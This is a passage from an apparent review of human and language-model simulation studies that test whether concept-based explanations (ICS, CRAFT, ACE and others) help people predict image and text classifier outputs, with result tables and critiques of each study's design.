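A score can match the model's output exactly and still be useless to its reader. Most human studies of concept explanations don't address this, because they test whether people recognise a concept, as ACE's tests of coherence did. In a *simulation test*, people predict the model's output, usually after studying explanations of its behaviour. The right answer is whatever the model outputs, even if it is wrong, so participants who simply name what they see give the wrong answer when the model makes a mistake.

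### Predicting "zebra"

Schrouff and colleagues tested whether ICS, their score that averages a concept's slope between a baseline and the image, helps people predict a model's output. They hand-picked 40 images from the internet. For each image, 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners said whether they would label it "zebra" themselves and whether they expected an Inception network to do so. All participants knew that the network recognises 92% of ImageNet's zebra images and saw some training images and three example predictions.

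The first group got no explanation. The second saw how six concepts scored across the zebra class: animal, stripes, savannah, four legs, horse shape and black-and-white colouring. The third also saw the six scores for the individual image.

| Explanation | People | Accuracy | Where the model was right | Where people disagreed on the label | Where the model was wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
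| None | 27 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Class ranking | 28 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Class ranking and per-image scores | 23 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

With per-image scores, people predicted the model correctly on about five more of the 40 images than with no explanation, a statistically significant improvement. The class ranking didn't help and may have made predictions slightly worse (p = 0.03, before correcting for multiple comparisons).

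The last column shows how much participants agreed about the model's predictions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The third group agreed about the model roughly as much as about what the pictures showed (0.57). Agreement is weaker evidence of understanding than accuracy, since people who all follow the same misleading score would also agree.

The internet images had no labels, so the researchers used the participants' answers and counted a label as clear if 80% agreed on it. Ten images missed this threshold, and the network was wrong on 11 others. On those 11, the gain from per-image scores was not significant. This is disappointing for anyone who wants to explain mistakes, although a test with so few images could easily miss a moderate gain. Some participants also doubted that six concepts were enough, and wondered whether a score of zero counted against "zebra".

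The published accuracy figures are slightly inconsistent. Without explanations, accuracy is 0.69 overall but lower in all three subsets, which is impossible if the subsets cover all 40 images. Weighting the subsets by size gives about 0.66 without explanations and 0.78 with per-image scores, so the gain is nearly the same as in the published overall figures.

Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that the task favoured explanations of single images. Many of the pictures were borderline cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey, where knowing that the network generally relies on animals and stripes doesn't help much. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about whether a class ranking helps people judge the model as a whole.

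### Scores that give away the answer

A more serious problem is that the third group saw scores for the image whose prediction they had to guess. ICS measures changes in the probability of "zebra". If that probability stays near zero all the way from the baseline to the image, every concept scores near zero. Participants could therefore do well by answering "zebra" whenever a score was clearly positive, without reading the concept's name. The instructions told them that a positive score meant a higher likelihood of "zebra". For example, all the scores were zero for the cross between a zebra and a donkey, and the network did not predict "zebra".

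A fourth group that saw the same scores under shuffled concept names would have shown how much the correct names helped. If its accuracy had also been near 0.82, they would have added nothing. Without that group, the experiment shows that ICS scores contain information about the prediction, but not that people understood the reasons for it.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) blanks out a concept's regions and divides the fall in the class's probability by the original probability. Falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and from 0.02 to 0.01 both score 0.5, so you can't tell from the score alone whether the model predicted the class.

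Experiments that replace people with language models show how easily a simulator can score well without any information about the classifier. *ConSim* (2025) introduced this method for concept explanations of text classifiers. It claims to be the first to apply simulation to concept explanations, which overlooks the ICS study. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended the experiments. On several datasets, a language model that knew only the task and the names of the classes scored above 0.7 at predicting the classifier's outputs. Half of the classifier's test predictions were wrong, so labelling every text correctly would score only 0.5. To score above 0.7, the language model must have repeated at least 40% of the classifier's errors.

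Explanations added little to this. In one task, the classes were dentist, physician and surgeon. One method's main concept for "dentist" was made up of terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another's was made up of terms such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", which counted against the class. The average score was 0.712 with both methods.

Replacing the class names with labels like "Class_1" created a different shortcut. Poché and colleagues added an explanation whose concepts were the names of the classes, and it beat every real concept method because it revealed what the labels stood for. They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and testing on more of the classifier's errors. People could use both shortcuts too, although language models may not behave like people.

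Participants in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) could have used the first shortcut. They labelled texts themselves, then saw an explanation and predicted the model's output. The researchers chose texts on which the models were 80 to 90% accurate, so anyone who labelled the texts correctly could ignore the explanations and still predict the output 80 to 90% of the time.

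### CRAFT's utility experiment

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) hide the explanations during the test so that they don't give away the answer. In each of three rounds, participants study five images with the model's predictions and explanations, then predict the model's output for seven new images. The *utility* of a method is their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who studied the same images and predictions without explanations, so a value above 1 means the explanations helped.

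Another group saw heatmaps of the eye-catching parts of each image, computed without the model. This control tested whether any extra picture would make people pay closer attention. These heatmaps didn't help much, with utilities of 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 in the three scenarios.

The first scenario uses a network that tells huskies from wolves by the background. The second uses leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart. The third uses photographs of red foxes and kit foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confuses. In the first and third scenarios, half of the predictions are wrong, so recognizing the animal isn't enough to predict the model's output.

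In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues used this design to test their own method and ACE. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three rounds.

| Explanation during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best of six heatmap methods | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, class-wide concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
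| CRAFT, with maps for each image | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

CRAFT clearly helped people discover the model's reliance on background. It also helped with the leaves, but hardly more than the best heatmaps did. The results for no explanation and for heatmaps are identical to those Colin and colleagues had already published, so the participants who saw concepts were presumably a later sample. That is another reason not to read much into a difference of one percentage point.

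The last two rows show that information about individual images raised accuracy by almost ten points for huskies and wolves, by 1.5 points for leaves, and not at all for foxes. CRAFT's maps show where a concept is, not how much it contributed, so even the large gain isn't evidence that a per-image relevance score helps people predict the model. Participants also didn't see explanations during the test, so they had to learn a rule that works for new images, which is closer to the purpose of a class-wide explanation.

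The fox result matters most for explaining mistakes. Colin and colleagues had suggested that heatmaps fail there because the parts they highlight look much alike in the two kinds of fox. CRAFT was supposed to show what the network detects in those parts, yet people who studied its explanations did worse than people who saw none. Either CRAFT's concepts didn't capture the difference between the foxes in a way people could use, or the network's mistakes don't follow a rule simple enough to learn from 15 examples.

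*VisionLogic* (2025), a newer method for finding visual concepts, also has people learn to predict a model's output by studying images, explanations and the model's predictions. It instructs them to focus on the model's behaviour rather than what they think is correct.

### How many concepts people can use

A longer list of concepts may account for more of the output, but it also gives people more to read. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, recruited 125 people online and showed them explanations of a scene classifier. Participants ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph, and the interface added up those concepts' weights for each of four scenes. The researchers took the scene with the highest total as the participant's prediction of the model's output. A separate group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

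| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The paper recommends using at most 32 concepts because of the fall in recognition and because 82% of people chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, while only 6% chose 64. The accuracy figures don't support that particular limit, since they are almost the same for 8 concepts as for 32. Using 8 also took less than half the time, so the results would support a limit of 8 just as well.

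The researchers used only photographs for which the correct concepts would lead to the model's actual prediction. Anyone who recognized the concepts perfectly would therefore have scored 100%, but people were wrong a third of the time because they overlooked concepts or saw ones that weren't there. With per-image scores, people don't have to identify the concepts themselves, because the computer measures how strongly each one is present. They would still have the same difficulty recognizing concepts if they wanted to check those measurements against the photograph.

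Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that an explanation depends heavily on the *probe dataset*, the labelled images that define the concepts. When they explained the same classifier with two such datasets, the leading concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

Concept vectors differed as much. For 32 concepts, the vectors trained on the two datasets had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular, although both sets detected their concepts well. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets caused this. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. An ICS score for "dog" could therefore change with the probe dataset for the same photograph and classifier, and people would learn a different rule from it. The researchers recommend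 a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data.

### Useful without being faithful, and the reverse

A simulation test measures how useful scores are for predicting the model, and unfaithful scores can be very useful for that. Suppose a method gives every photograph that the model labels "police van" the average contributions from the four police vans earlier (4.5 for lettering, 2 for the wheel and 0.5 for asphalt), and gives every other photograph zeros. People who saw these scores could predict perfectly whether the model chose the label "police van". But the method would still report lettering as the main reason for photograph B, where the word "police" is out of sight.

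An unfaithful explanation can also help when explanations are hidden during the test. If a network responds to the bluish light in snowy scenes and the explanation names snow, people will predict correctly as long as the two occur together, but would fail on a snowy scene at sunset.

A faithful score can fail to help people predict the model for several reasons. People may overlook the concepts, as in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, or may already predict the model so well that no explanation could improve their accuracy. The score may also leave out the rival class. In photograph B, the exact contributions add up to 5, which is higher than the rival's logit of 4, but the model would choose the rival if its logit were 6.

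Colin and colleagues compared the utility of heatmap methods with their results in deletion tests and found at most a weak relation, possibly a negative one. Some of the least useful methods had the best deletion results. These findings show that a good deletion curve can't replace a test with people. They don't show that faithfulness makes explanations less useful, because the study covered only six methods and three scenarios and used deletion as its only measure of faithfulness.

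*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) separates the two properties by making explanations wrong on purpose. Participants learn to predict a time-series classifier's outputs from heatmaps that overlap 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the region that distinguishes the classes. A similar experiment with concepts could start from exact contributions and shift a known amount of credit from one concept to another.

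Two other recent studies measure people's opinion of the model instead. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), participants saw the AI's decision about one image, along with images illustrating a concept, and rated how well the AI had done its job. *When more precision is worse* (2026) used the same kind of rating for decisions about whether railway scenes were dangerous. Such ratings can show whether people notice an unsuitable concept, but a high rating doesn't mean that the participant could predict the model's next decision.

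Asking people what the model relies on, when the answer is known, comes closer to testing both properties at once. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, trained a network on artificial pictures of two block-shaped animals. When they changed one attribute at a time, changing the position of the legs altered the network's label in 42% of cases, and changing the animal's colour altered it in 7%. They asked 240 people which attributes mattered to the network. People who saw automatically discovered concepts did worse than people who saw only a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's output.

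The concepts in that study had no per-image scores, and none had a correlation above 0.34 with the logit, so better concepts might have improved the results. But the grid is a sensible and demanding baseline. Participants in the ICS study who got no explanation saw only three example predictions, and the gap might have been smaller if they had seen 50.

A more direct test of per-image scores would ask about an altered photograph. Suppose people see the exact contributions for photograph B and the rival's logit of 4, and have to say what the model will predict if the wheel is covered. They can work this out from the contributions, but not from the original label alone. Without the wheel's 4, the logit falls from 5 to 1, below the rival's 4, so the label changes. The photograph has no lettering, so covering the place where it would be changes nothing. People who saw only the class averages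 would get both questions wrong, because they would expect the van to keep its label without the wheel and lose it without the lettering.
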